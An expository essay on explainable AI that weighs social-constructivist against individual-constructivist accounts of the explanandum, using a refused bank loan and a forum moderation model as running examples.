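# Is what an AI explanation must explain constructed socially or individually?

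## What an explanandum is, and what it means to call it constructed

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed mostly because of machine learning. Developers choose a learning system's architecture and the data it learns from, but the training process sets the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, so even the developers may not know why the system produced a given output. Any explanation that XAI researchers produce is of something that somebody wants explained, which philosophers of science call the *explanandum* (plural: explananda).

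Researchers who have studied the explanandum, or what an explanation must explain, disagree about what determines it. On the social view, people decide this together, and their information needs and social context shape the result. On the individual view, each person constructs the explanandum as a mental representation, which may be partial or wrong.

The dispute got its name in Social XAI, the strand of the field that treats explaining as an interaction between a person and a system. *A BFO-based ontological analysis of entities in Social XAI* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano, 2025) lists the "social constructivist vs. individual constructivist perspective on explanandum" among several "seemingly paradoxical views". It proposes to resolve the paradox with Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a standard set of top-level categories for classifying whatever exists in a field. Whether the paradox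 is only apparent depends on what "explanandum" and "constructed" mean, and writers use both words in several ways.

### Explanandum, explanans, explainer, explainee

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the classic definitions of explanandum and *explanans*. In its first example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column drops briefly before rising. The column drops because the glass heats and expands first, which leaves the mercury more room. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The explanandum is the sentence stating that the column drops and then rises. The explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. Some of these state conditions (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, it is in hot water) and others state general laws, such as those of thermal expansion. For the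 explanation to be sound, the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, the derivation must need the laws, and the explanans must be true and testable by observation or experiment.

This scheme includes nobody who receives the explanation. XAI had to add people, and much of its vocabulary for doing so appears in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a long survey of what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science can offer the field. The *explainer* is whoever gives the explanation, human or machine, and the *explainee* is the person who gets it. Miller notes that "explanation" covers three things: the thinking by which someone identifies an event's causes and selects some of them, the product of that thinking, and the social process of conveying that knowledge to someone else. An earlier paper, *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory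 Interactions* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano), reserves "explanation" for the process that unfolds in time and "explanans" for the thing that persists. In XAI, the explanans can be a chart, a ranked list of inputs or a sentence in a chat window instead of a set of laws, as long as somebody offers it to explain something.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a credit model that takes in an applicant's income, date of birth, home address and other details, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a safer borrower, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. One applicant scores 0.46, so the model's output is a refusal. The applicant asks for an explanation. So do the bank clerk who typed in the details and now has to face the applicant, and an auditor checking the bank's lending.

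Lending is a common example in this literature. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) discusses a loan risk system taken from *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), in which Tomsett and colleagues ask who can interpret a system rather than whether it is interpretable. They distinguish six roles: the applicant ("decision-subject"), the clerk ("operator"), the auditor ("examiner"), the system's creators, the staff who make decisions based on its output, and the people whose past records were used to train it.

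Zednik argues that each role requires its own kind of knowledge. A bank teller can operate the system knowing only what sort of value goes in each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve it must know about the variables between input and output. Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements someone could cite to explain what the system did. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and the same credit model can be clear enough to a teller while being opaque to an auditor.

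A person's *information need* is what they have to find out to do or decide something. The applicant, who is deciding whether to apply again, needs to know what would raise the score by 0.04. The clerk needs to know whether the details were entered correctly and what to tell the applicant. To judge whether the bank is breaking discrimination law, the auditor needs to know whether home address works as a stand-in for ethnicity across thousands of applications.

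There may be three explananda here, one per person, or there may be one explanandum, the refusal, for which each person needs a different explanans. Zednik's roles fit either description, and which one is right depends on what the word "explanandum" refers to.

### Four things that go by the name

In its plainest use, "explanandum" names an object or event in the world. Miller writes of "a given event, called the explanandum". *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "entity that is explained". *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, 2024) calls it "the object of explanation", which in that study was the board game Quarto. In this sense, the applicant and the clerk have the same explanandum, because there was only one refusal. The auditor's is arguably different,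 because a model that scores thousands of people is a lasting object, while a refusal is a single event.

Other definitions tie the explanandum to a question. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying XAI methods, describes an explanation as a product that "addresses an explanatory question", and allows for several kinds of question: why the model gave an output, why it gave that output and not another, what would have happened with different inputs, what someone could realistically change, and how the model behaves overall. If the explanandum is the question, the applicant who asks what to change and the auditor who asks about overall behavior have different explananda, even when they are looking at the same model.

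Hempel and Oppenheim's definition is close to this one. They defined the explanandum as "the sentence describing the phenomenon to be explained (not that phenomenon itself)", and a why-question contains such a sentence, the part that the questioner takes to be true. The loan example shows why the difference between the sentence and the phenomenon matters. "The model returned 0.46" and "the applicant fell short of the bank's standard" describe the same episode, but the threshold of 0.50 helps explain only the second. With a threshold of 0.45, the applicant would have got the loan with the same score.

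In a third use, the explanandum is a mental representation. The applicant may picture the refusal as a verdict on self-employed people, the clerk may picture a red light on a screen, and the auditor may picture a curve fitted to a population. On the individual view, these representations are the explananda. The wording of related research suggests otherwise. *Models of the situation, the explanandum, and the interaction partner* (Buhl, Vollmer and colleagues, 2026) has a section headed "Mental Representations of the Explanandum", a phrase that distinguishes the explanandum from the representation of it.

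Finally, "explanandum" can refer to a *knowledge gap*, the difference between what an explainee understands and what the explanation should bring them to understand. The applicant knows that the bank refused the loan but doesn't know which details lowered the score. Some writers in Social XAI use "knowledge gap" and "explanandum" interchangeably, but the two differ, because a good explanation closes the gap while the refusal it explains remains.

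Authors move between these uses, sometimes within a few pages. Miller first treats the explanandum as a "given event" and, one subsection later, follows the philosopher Overton in treating it as the presupposition of a why-question. For example, "Why did the bank refuse the loan?" presupposes that the bank refused it. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) said openly that he would use the word "ambiguously" to refer to either the statement or the phenomenon. This did little harm in his case, because each statement was paired with the phenomenon it described, so a reader could always tell which phenomenon was at issue.

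The ambiguity causes more confusion in the present dispute. The claim that the explanandum changes while people talk is obviously true if the explanandum is a knowledge gap, since the point of talking is to change that gap. The claim is often true if the explanandum is a question. It is false if the explanandum is a refusal that happened last week, whatever the clerk and the applicant say about it later. Two researchers could therefore dispute the claim at length without disagreeing about anything that happens at the bank's counter.

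### What "constructed" can mean

The dispute is also about what "construct" means. To construct something can mean to bring it into existence, as a builder constructs a bridge. Much of the loan case is constructed in this sense. The bank set the threshold, and there would be no refusal without a bank that has lending rules. But all of this was in place before anyone asked for an explanation. The conversation itself can create a question, or a gap. Suppose the applicant asks about income, and the clerk mentions that time at the current address also counts. The applicant now wants to know why an address matters, which nobody was wondering before the conversation.

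In a weaker sense, constructing an explanandum means selecting it. The explainer and the explainee choose which of the things that are true of the refusal to discuss. Schaffer and colleagues say the two parties "negotiate which aspects of the explanandum need to be addressed", which implies that those aspects exist before the negotiation. They sort the aspects of any technical artefact into two groups. "Architecture" covers what one can observe and measure, such as the pieces and rules of Quarto, and "Relevance" covers goals, purposes and meaning, such as how a rule helps a player who is trying to win. A clerk could likewise explain how the model combines its inputs or what the bank wants a score for, but choosing one of these as the topic doesn't make it true.

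In the remaining sense, representation, to construct the refusal is to form a picture of it from what one already knows and expects. The picture is new and belongs to one person, and it can be wrong about the refusal. For example, an applicant might believe that a member of staff read the file and disliked it, and would then probably ask the clerk the wrong questions.

Calling an explanandum constructed commits a writer to much more in some of these senses than in others. Hardly anyone would deny that people represent a refused loan differently, or that a conversation about it has to leave things out. The claim that an explanandum does not exist until people talk about it is much stronger. It is hard to make sense of if the explanandum is an event that is already over, but reasonable if "explanandum" means a question or a gap.

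Social XAI uses the term *co-construction* for the way explainer and explainee shape an explanation between them, turn by turn. In the definition that Buschmeier and colleagues give, though, the two parties "iteratively co-construct an explanans" of the entity under explanation, and the entity itself may not change. Explaining could be a joint activity throughout and its target still be fixed before it began, so evidence that people construct explanations together does not yet show that they construct explananda together.

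### Where the two constructivisms come from

Both labels in the dispute come from the study of learning. Individual constructivism goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build their own structures of thought by fitting new experience into the schemes they have and altering the schemes when it doesn't fit. Ernst von Glasersfeld later argued, more radically, that because nobody can step outside experience to compare knowledge with the world, we can ask only that knowledge work for the person who holds it. Social constructivism descends from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that the higher mental abilities appear first between people and only afterwards inside the child, who can do with an adult's help today what he or she will manage alone later. The difference between the two kinds is more a matter of emphasis than the labels suggest, since Piaget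 thought that arguing with other children helped a child's reasoning develop, and Vygotsky thought that the individual eventually makes the shared ability his or her own.

These were theories of how people come to know things, and applying them to explananda takes an extra step. The step is small if the explanandum is a representation or a knowledge gap, because both are states of a knower, but large if it is a refused loan, which is not. The labels are also not always used consistently. Buschmeier and colleagues appeal to "a social constructivist view", citing a review by the education researcher Annemarie Palincsar, to support the point that knowledge has subjective parts that depend on a person's goals and prior knowledge. Their example, that two people who read the same book will not have the same knowledge afterwards, would also fit von Glasersfeld's theory.

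## The social view: the explanandum is settled between people

*Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest statement of the social view. Its twenty authors worked at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, in fields from linguistics and sociology to mechanical engineering. Two of them, Cimiano and Buschmeier, also worked on the ontological analysis by Booshehri and colleagues, which treats the social view as one side of a paradox. The 2020 paper proposes a way to design AI systems and begins by identifying three faults in how XAI researchers had thought about explanation.

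### Three faults in earlier explainable AI

One mistake is to believe that an explanation is complete once it accurately describes the inside of a system. According to Rohlfing and colleagues, this belief assumes that the explanandum exists whether or not anyone talks about it, that giving people information is enough to make them understand, and that people who understand can then act. A bank that held this belief could publish the code and internal numbers of its credit model and consider every refusal explained. It would give the applicant, the clerk and the auditor the same files, treating explainees as interchangeable. In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems*, the computer scientist Kary Främling similarly says that existing explanatory models mainly serve professionals, and that people whose loan applications fail have no way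 to understand the information.

Rohlfing and colleagues also think the usual remedy, personalization, doesn't go far enough. A designer can have a system store facts about its user, such as their expertise and available time, and choose an explanation to match. The bank's system, for example, might record that the applicant is a layperson and print a short letter in plain language. But a profile completed before the conversation can't include what the applicant has understood during it, so the researchers want the system to track the explainee's understanding as it changes.

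The remaining fault is that XAI researchers usually assume the knowledge gap exists before the explanation starts, stays fixed, and can be identified in advance. Rohlfing and colleagues, who like some other writers use "knowledge gap" and "explanandum" interchangeably, reply that "identifying/agreeing on the knowledge gap is itself an outcome of the interaction".

### A moving target

Their argument rests on a difference between scientific and everyday explanation. A scientific explanation, as they describe it, targets a definite phenomenon and is meant to be exact and complete. In everyday talk, people often begin without a specific information need. The explanandum is a "moving target" because they discover what they don't know as they go along, and clearing up one point can expose another.

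Rohlfing and colleagues give the example of a person looking for a job. A deep-learning algorithm compares this person with similar clients and recommends a very unusual combination of further training. The job seeker may want the reasons for the recommendation, perhaps to challenge it, or may want to know whether to accept it and what to do next. After learning a little about, say, health services, the same person may want to know something else. Rohlfing and colleagues think it is hard to foresee which of these the system will have to explain.

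They also conclude, more boldly, that in natural conversation "the object of explanation might not exist before the interactional exchange". As with the refused loan, the output must exist beforehand, but the gap between what the explainee understands and what they should understand may not. Buschmeier and colleagues, quoting the psychologist Frank Keil, say that explanations have "relatively unclear end states". If nobody can say beforehand what the explainee should end up understanding, that gap can't be measured beforehand.

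### Monitoring and scaffolding

Rohlfing and colleagues distinguish a microlevel, the turns of a single conversation, from a macrolevel, the social arrangements in which the conversation takes place. At the microlevel, they expect two mechanisms to produce the explanandum. One is *monitoring*, which means watching the other person for signs of understanding or confusion, such as a nod, a frown or a question that misses the point. They cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. That result comes from research on conversation in general, and they say researchers still need to check whether such findings hold for explaining.

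*Scaffolding* is help that lets learners do what they could not yet do alone. The term comes from studies of adults helping children with a task. The adult breaks the task into parts, points out what the child would miss, and withdraws the help as the child improves. Rohlfing and colleagues apply the idea to explanation, but in their account the explainee also helps the explainer. An applicant who says "I understand the threshold, I just don't see what I did wrong" tells the clerk to leave out the threshold. Through this help, the partners "arrive first at the explanandum" and then at an understanding of it.

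The paper includes a formal sketch of the process, which uses four quantities:

- C_EE(t) is the explainee's conception of the explanandum at time t.
- C_ER is the explainer's own conception of it.
- M_ER(C_EE(t)) is the explainer's estimate of the explainee's conception. The explainer has to infer it from signals, having no direct access to what the other person thinks.
- G_ER(t) is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand. It can change too.

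The explainer repeatedly compares the goal, G_ER(t), with the estimate, M_ER(C_EE(t)), and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose the applicant says, "But I earn more than I did last year." The clerk infers that the applicant thinks income decided the matter. The clerk wants the applicant to know that a recent change of address also counted, and so mentions it. If the applicant then asks whether to try again in the spring, the clerk adopts a new goal, that the applicant know what would raise the score. The clerk now has a different gap to close, although the refusal has not changed.

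This sketch is less social than the prose around it. Each quantity belongs to one person, and the difference that drives the explanation is between a goal and an estimate (part of what psychologists call a partner model), both in the explainer's head. The sketch has symbols for the two conceptions of the explanandum, but none for the explanandum itself or for anything the clerk and the applicant have agreed on. Rohlfing and colleagues list open questions, including how an explainer computes the difference and how the goal changes in response to the explainee. They also acknowledge that the sketch doesn't yet cover the macrolevel.

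### Roles and routines

On the macrolevel, explaining is a *social practice*, an established pattern of joint action. Rohlfing and colleagues take their account of this pattern from the linguist Miriam Morek, who compared how children explain things at home and in class. Morek divides it into five "jobs": the speakers establish that a topic is relevant, constitute an explanandum, set out the relations that explain it, close the explanation, and move on to other talk. The second job is the important one for the social view because the speakers have to constitute the explanandum, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme starts with it already in place.

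The practice comes with roles. Hulstijn (2026), in *Roles and Relationships*, holds that once someone has adopted a role, their expertise, responsibilities, norms and powers are clear. At the bank, the clerk can go through the applicant's details but probably has no authority to defend the lending policy, while the auditor can demand the records of thousands of decisions. If the applicant demanded those records, the clerk would refuse and return to the applicant's own case. So before anyone speaks, roles already limit what the explanandum can be. Rohlfing and colleagues say that people can confirm or alter the pattern as they talk, so these limits can change.

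Roles also affect what people are willing to ask. Explainees are under some pressure to show that they have understood, and Rohlfing and colleagues suggest that this pressure may be lower when the explainer is a machine. They cite a study by Howley and colleagues in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher. An applicant might therefore admit to a chatbot a confusion that they would never have mentioned at the counter. Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026), in *Responsibilities in sXAI*, expect that once such systems adapt well enough, people will regard them as partners, with person and system each taking a role in the dialogue.

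### A weaker claim about explanation, and a handbook

Miller also describes explanation as social in his survey, but he makes a weaker claim. One of his four main findings is that explanations transfer knowledge as part of a conversation or other interaction, and that explainers tailor them to what they think the explainee believes. A clerk who thinks the applicant already knows about the threshold will not mention it. This changes the explanans, but the explanandum can stay the same, just as a doctor can explain one fracture first to the patient and then to a colleague.

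Miller's finding that people ask why one thing happened instead of another bears more directly on the explanandum, because two people asking about the same event may have different alternatives in mind. The questioner therefore affects what needs explaining. But a questioner can think of the alternative alone, before speaking to anybody, so the finding doesn't show that the explanandum is a joint product. Rohlfing and colleagues object that Miller treats explaining as "knowledge transfer", which is only the third of Morek's five jobs. By that stage the speakers have already constituted an explanandum, and a theory of transfer doesn't explain how they did so.

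Social XAI now has a handbook, *Social explainable AI*, edited by Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026), which grew out of a four-day meeting in Japan. In the meeting's report, *Social Explainable AI*, Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023) proposed that explanations fit their users when they "emerge at the interface" between explainer and explainee, and that the partners need to agree on a goal and maintain it. The handbook similarly defines social XAI as systems that can adapt their explaining to users step by step, as the context unfolds, so that person and machine both help to produce a relevant explanation. These statements concern explanations and goals, so someone could accept all of them and still think that the explanandum was fixed from the start.

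*Components of an explanation for co-constructive sXAI*, a handbook chapter by Vollmer, Buhl and colleagues, has a separate section on the explanandum, after one on the roles of explainer and explainee and before one on the explanans. The title applies "co-constructive" to social XAI as a whole, and the explanandum can be a component of an explanation whether it is constructed socially or individually. Främling and colleagues' outline for another chapter, on models of the explanandum, leans toward the individual view. It includes the words "AI's, explainee's" in brackets, which suggests one model for the machine and another for the person.

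### Three strengths of the social view

This literature contains at least three claims about the explanandum, which differ in strength. A conversation at the bank helps to separate them.

The applicant asks the clerk why the bank refused the loan. The clerk says that the score was 0.46 and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. The applicant had assumed that the score depended only on income, and asks what was wrong with their income. The clerk says there was not much wrong with it, but the applicant moved house four months ago, and time at the current address also counts. The applicant asks whether waiting would help. The clerk enters the application again with two years at the address, and the model returns 0.52. The applicant had moved to look after a parent, and now asks why the bank treats moving house as a bad sign, but the clerk doesn't know.

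The weakest claim is that people's information needs determine the explanandum. Many facts are true of the credit model, but the applicant wants to apply again, so the one worth explaining is what would raise the score by 0.04. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) similarly describe explanation design as asking who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how. The bank could learn much of this by surveying past applicants months before this one applied. People who hold the individual view can also accept the claim, since a need can belong to one person.

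A stronger claim is that conversation changes the explanandum. Surveying the applicant beforehand would not have revealed the question about the bank's attitude to moving house, because the applicant didn't have that question until the clerk mentioned the address. Rohlfing and colleagues call this a "moving target". It matters to designers because most current XAI methods, as Främling and colleagues observe, offer a single kind of explanatory element, such as how much each input contributed to the output. A list of those contributions would have answered the applicant's question about income, which no longer mattered, but not the question about the bank's reasons.

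The strongest claim is that context constitutes the explanandum, so without the context there would be nothing of that kind to explain. Rohlfing and colleagues come close to this when they discuss technical artefacts. How a car works is a mechanical matter, but its purpose, they say, is a "social ascription" rather than an objective part of the car, and anyone who explains how to drive one has to rely on that ascription. Similarly, the refusal depends on the bank's lending rule, and the applicant's last question presupposes that a bank ought to have reasons for its rules. If the bank gave out loans by lottery, rejected applicants would have no policy on addresses to ask about.

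The loan case therefore supports this strongest claim if "context" means the bank's existing rules, but not if it means the conversation.

### A target that belongs to no single user

The explanandum is harder to attribute to one person when the explainee is a group. In the loan case, a reader could easily suspect that it is really the applicant's and that the clerk only helps to find it.

Suppose an online forum for people with a chronic illness forbids medical advice, and its moderators use an AI model to hide posts that break the rule. One member asks why a post about changing the dose of a drug has disappeared. Another asks about a hidden post that only described side effects. A third has had no posts hidden but has noticed that threads about one drug keep losing posts. After a week of argument, the members ask the moderators why the model treats personal experience with this drug as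 advice. None of them began with that question, and explaining why any single post was hidden would not answer it.

Personalized explanations could make matters worse. If the system tells one member that a post contained a number of milligrams and tells another that a post recommended stopping treatment, both statements may be true, but members who compare these explanations may conclude that the system is making up its reasons. Främling and colleagues warn about this, saying that a system should be consistent across the people it explains things to and that its explanations should not seem contradictory to members of the same group who talk to each other. To meet that standard, a designer has to consider what the forum's members as a group want explained, and probably has to publish the answer where they can all read it.

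A defender of the individual view could reply that the forum's question is just the overlap between many people's private questions, which may be true but is less convincing for the rule. What counts as "medical advice" on this forum depends on how members and moderators have applied the phrase over the years. A newcomer who takes it to mean "advice from doctors" has misunderstood the rule. So part of what needs explaining has a public meaning that no member can change alone. The model's classifications don't depend on the members in this way. Members can argue about which ones need explaining, but the model had already hidden the posts before they started.

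A group can also fail to agree. Two or three confident members may write the question that goes to the moderators when quieter members wanted to ask something else. The social view needs a way to distinguish a group settling on an explanandum from a few people choosing one for it.

### Whether talk creates what it changes

Rohlfing and colleagues observe that explananda shift during conversation and suggest that they may not exist beforehand. This doesn't follow, because people can pass from one existing target to another, and an observer would see the same shifting conversation. At the bank, the applicant's attention moves from income to the address, but the model gave weight to the address long before either person in the conversation mentioned it. The phrase "arrive first at the explanandum" fits this reading but proves little, since people also arrive at agreements that did not exist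 until they made them.

The social view has a good reply if the explanandum is a knowledge gap. A gap depends on what an explanation *should* achieve, so it exists only once somebody has set a goal. Before the conversation, the applicant did not know the weight of the address, the name of the company that built the model or the programming language it was written in, among other things. Ignorance of the programming language was never a gap that anyone needed to close. The conversation led the clerk and the applicant to set a goal, and on this reading it thereby turned some of the applicant's ignorance into a gap.

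Still, the applicant might have reached the same question alone. Suppose the bank had enclosed a leaflet with the refusal, saying that the score depends partly on time at the current address. The applicant could read it and wonder why a bank should care about that, without talking to anyone. If a leaflet can prompt the question, then the clerk's remark was one possible cause of it, and the question itself belongs to the applicant. The individual view predicts this, since it holds that a person's representation changes when new information comes in, whatever the source. Recordings of conversations in which the target shifts therefore can't decide between the two views. A fairer test would compare people who talk to an explainer with people who get the same information on paper, and see whether they end up asking different questions.

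A leaflet could not share a task with the applicant, as the clerk does when the two of them set out to discover whether waiting would help. The applicant can then complain if the clerk digresses into the history of credit scoring, and the clerk can ask whether they have finished. Neither could have created that arrangement alone. If "explanandum" means what two people have undertaken to explain together, the social view is right about it.

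The conversation also leads to a new output. When the clerk enters the application again, the model returns 0.52, and the applicant can ask for an explanation of that as well. The original output, 0.46, existed before the conversation, so claiming that the conversation constituted it too would require a more radical theory, like those some writers draw from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad.

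## The individual view: the explanandum is each person's own representation

On the individual view, an applicant learns from the clerk much as they would from a leaflet. They fit the new information into their picture of the refusal, and they want an explanation of whatever is still missing or puzzling in that picture.

On the individual view, people can ask only about things they already have some idea of. The applicant can't ask why four months at an address lowered the score without some idea that the address counts, and the clerk can explain the refusal only as the clerk understands it. In *Adding Why to What?*, a study of people explaining a board game, Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023) write that the content of an explanation depends on the explanandum, or "more precisely the EX's mental representation of that explanandum" (EX is the explainer), and on what the explainee needs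 to know. If questions and answers both come from mental representations, and an explanation succeeds by improving one, then its target, on this view, seems to be a representation rather than the refusal itself.

### How people build a representation and revise it

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) uses the psychologists' term "mental model" for any mental representation that encodes a person's beliefs and knowledge, whether of causes, intentions or the layout of a room. It cites Philip Johnson-Laird's view that understanding something means having a working model of it in one's mind, which one can use to predict what it will do. On this view, a good AI explanation fits the recipient's mental model. Because the fit varies with the recipient, their goal and the circumstances, the paper calls the search for good explanations an ill-defined problem.

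According to Buschmeier and colleagues, people build these models from their own experiences, experiences they have heard or read about, and knowledge of familiar things. An applicant who has never encountered a credit model but has sat exams may picture 0.46 as an exam mark, with points taken off for mistakes. Schaffer and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that a person first identifies the elements of a system and then works out how they affect one another. The applicant might first learn that income and address both count, and only later that a higher income can make up for a recent move. When their model stops working, people add accurate information or remove what was wrong. They also differ in ability and in what they think a thing is for, so they end up with different models of the same thing.

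Prior knowledge affects what kind of thing a person takes the explanandum to be. Buschmeier and colleagues cite research by Chi and colleagues on how people sort physics problems. Experts grouped the problems by the principles needed to solve them, while novices grouped the same problems by the objects mentioned in them. This supports the individual view more than an ordinary difference of opinion would, because people who disagree about what kind of problem they face will also disagree about what would explain it.

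Buschmeier and colleagues also cite a finding by Williams and Lombrozo that greater prior knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to better explanations. For example, a loan applicant who worked in a bank thirty years ago, when a manager interviewed every borrower, may be quicker than a beginner to look for a person to blame.

### One refusal, three representations

Suppose the bank's software can print a list of how much each detail moved the applicant's score from 0.53, the score of a typical application. Time at the current address lowered it by 0.06, income lowered it by 0.02, and a record of repaying earlier loans raised it by 0.01, which gives 0.46. The applicant, the clerk and the auditor all receive this list.

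The clerk pictures the refusal as a form with a bad entry somewhere and wants to know which entry is bad. The list shows this at a glance.

The applicant imagines the decision as a verdict on self-employed people. Nothing on the list mentions self-employment, but the applicant may well read the 0.02 for income as a euphemism for it. *GFGE* makes the general point that a recipient's interpretation can differ from what the analyst meant, and here an accurate list would strengthen a false belief. Even an applicant who read the list correctly wouldn't learn whether six months at the address would be enough, because the list gives the size of the loss but not how it shrinks with time.

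The auditor pictures a rule that the bank applies to thousands of people, including this applicant. The auditor can't learn from a list about one application whether recent moves are more common in one ethnic group than another.

People can require different explanations even when they have the same information needs. This matters because a defender of the social view could attribute the differences among these three people to their needs. Suppose two applicants both want to know what to change before they apply again in the spring. One pictures a table of points, and the other pictures a member of staff who reads files and takes dislikes to people. "Wait until you have been at your address for two years" is a complete answer for the first applicant, but the second hears an excuse and asks whom to complain to. The output and the need are the same, so they must require different explanations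 because they represent the refusal differently, which an account that mentions only needs and roles would miss.

### Three models in use at once

Buhl and colleagues organize their handbook chapter around models of three things an explainer has to keep in mind, which are the situation, the explanandum and the interaction partner. They distinguish the situation from its context and discuss the dimensions, preconditions and development of the partner model. They also discuss knowledge graphs, which are networks of things joined by labeled relations, as a way to put the models into software.

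At the bank, the clerk's model of the situation might include the queue behind the applicant and the rule that clerks may not discuss lending policy. The clerk's model of the explanandum is the clerk's own account of the refusal, which is that the address lowered the score to 0.46. The partner model is what the clerk believes about the applicant. Schaffer and colleagues say it can cover the partner's emotions, motivation, existing and developing knowledge, interests, and ability to understand. Their study looks at knowledge and interests, because an explainer has to work out what the partner already knows and what they want to know.

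The partner model therefore contains another version of the explanandum, the clerk's guess at how the applicant pictures the refusal. The applicant is guessing too, perhaps that the clerk knows the real reason and isn't allowed to give it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes explainer and learner as having "mental models of the mental models of each other". The clerk and the applicant thus hold at least four representations of one refusal, and any of them can be wrong. A clerk who understands the credit model perfectly but misjudges the applicant may correctly explain how the address affected the decision when the applicant expects an explanation about prejudice.

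Linguists call the shaping of speech to suit a particular listener "recipient design". Deppermann (2015), in *When recipient design fails*, examined it in video recordings of German driving lessons. Speakers rely on a partner model that they keep updating. Until they have some shared experience with the listener, they fall back on social categories such as "young" or "self-employed". In some lessons, the instructor's requests depended on knowledge that only the instructor had, so the students could not work out what the instructor expected and cooperation broke down. Deppermann holds that this shaping always relies on the listener "as conceived of by the speaker, but never on the factual recipient", which strongly supports the individual view.

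### Private understanding and public displays

On the individual view, the clerk can't directly observe what the applicant understands. *Retrospection and understanding in interaction* (Deppermann, 2015) gives the reason. As Booshehri and colleagues report the position, understanding is a private mental process that other people have no access to, so they can't check it or react to it. They can react only to *understanding displays*, the signs by which people show how well they are following, such as a nod, a puzzled "huh?" or a question.

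These displays have a regular place in conversation. In Deppermann's account of the driving lessons, mutual understanding takes at least three steps. Someone says something, the other person shows how they took it, and the first speaker shows whether that was right. The clerk says that time at the address counts, the applicant says, "So I shouldn't have moved," and the clerk replies that moving was fine but applying so soon afterward was not. In a simpler case from Zinken and Kuettner's *Offering an interpretation* (2022), someone asks the time and another person tells them. The answer makes public how that person understood the question.

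If an explanation aims at understanding, and understanding is private, then the explanation works on something that belongs to one person. The clerk and the applicant can share a printout and a conversation, but each has to reach their own understanding.

Calling understanding "private" can mean that it is a state of a single person, which is hard to deny. It can also mean that only this person can tell whether they understand, which is false. Buschmeier and colleagues separate subjective understanding, how well people think they have understood, from objective understanding, how well they actually have, and expect the two to diverge. They describe work by Hindmarsh and colleagues on the supervisors of dental students. A student may claim to understand a procedure, but how they move to look into the patient's mouth can reveal that they don't. The supervisor then knows something about the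 student's understanding that the student doesn't. Buschmeier and colleagues also cite Goldin-Meadow's research on learners who failed a mathematics problem and couldn't explain it, but whose gestures contained the relevant information.

So explainees are not the final authorities on their own representations. This is compatible with the individual view, because a representation can belong to one person without that person knowing it best. But the privacy argument becomes much weaker once other people can often infer the representation from what its owner does.

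Researchers on conversation have drawn a different lesson. *How does 'cognition' matter to the analysis of talk-in-interaction?* describes how conversation analysts and discursive psychologists, who study talk as it happens, refuse to explain it by making assumptions about mental processes. They examine how people talk about mental states or display them to one another. If a speaker's mental processes are inaccessible, that is a reason to study what passes between speakers, so a supporter of the social view could equally cite Deppermann.

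### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish two forms of understanding that an explanation can produce. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is the case, and *enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep. A native English speaker who chooses correctly between "I read" and "I am reading" but can't justify the choice has deep enabledness with shallow comprehension. Someone who knows all about spinning wheels and the properties of fibers but doesn't know how fast to draw out the wool has deep comprehension with shallow enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues consider such extreme mismatches rare, because gains in one form usually bring gains in the other.

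Buschmeier and colleagues apply the distinction to their own example of a loan refusal. A client applies on a bank's website, which can show how a different application would have fared. After the refusal, the client asks about income and the loan's size, term and purpose. The client comprehends that these inputs are not independent, and that small changes to several of them may work better than one large change. With more experiments, the client learns to predict the decision and to see which loans they could get. This looks like the individual view in practice, since the client builds a model of the system by testing it, with no human partner. But Buschmeier and colleagues object that the client has to know how to ask such questions and interpret the answers, and so bears the whole responsibility for understanding.

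The distinction also affects whose explanandum counts, although Buschmeier and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. If the aim is enabledness, the explainee's explanandum should usually take priority, because the test is whether the applicant can now do what they set out to do. A clerk who explains how to get a smaller loan has not helped someone who needs the full amount. If the aim is comprehension, the explainee's picture can't be the standard, because the applicant may come away with a detailed and satisfying account of the credit model that is entirely wrong. Someone would have to compare the account with the model to find out. Buschmeier and colleagues think people are more likely to misjudge their own comprehension than their own enabledness. That seems right, because people tend to discover that they can't do something when they try it.

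### Coherence with further observations

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of a test for successful explanation that looks only at the explainee's mental model. In their terms, an explanation of an AI system's behavior succeeds if it leaves the explainee with a *coherent* mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system do not contradict. Their simplest illustration is a ball hidden under a cup. The theory that the ball still exists fits what people see when they lift the cup.

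Suppose the applicant thinks the bank's model turns down self-employed people, but then a self-employed neighbor gets a loan from the same bank. The applicant now thinks the model turns down self-employed people who have recently moved. When a salaried friend who has just moved is also refused, the applicant drops self-employment from the theory. Jacovi and colleagues don't see these contradictions as failures, because they think explaining consists of finding and repairing them, round after round. They conclude that explanation is ideally interactive.

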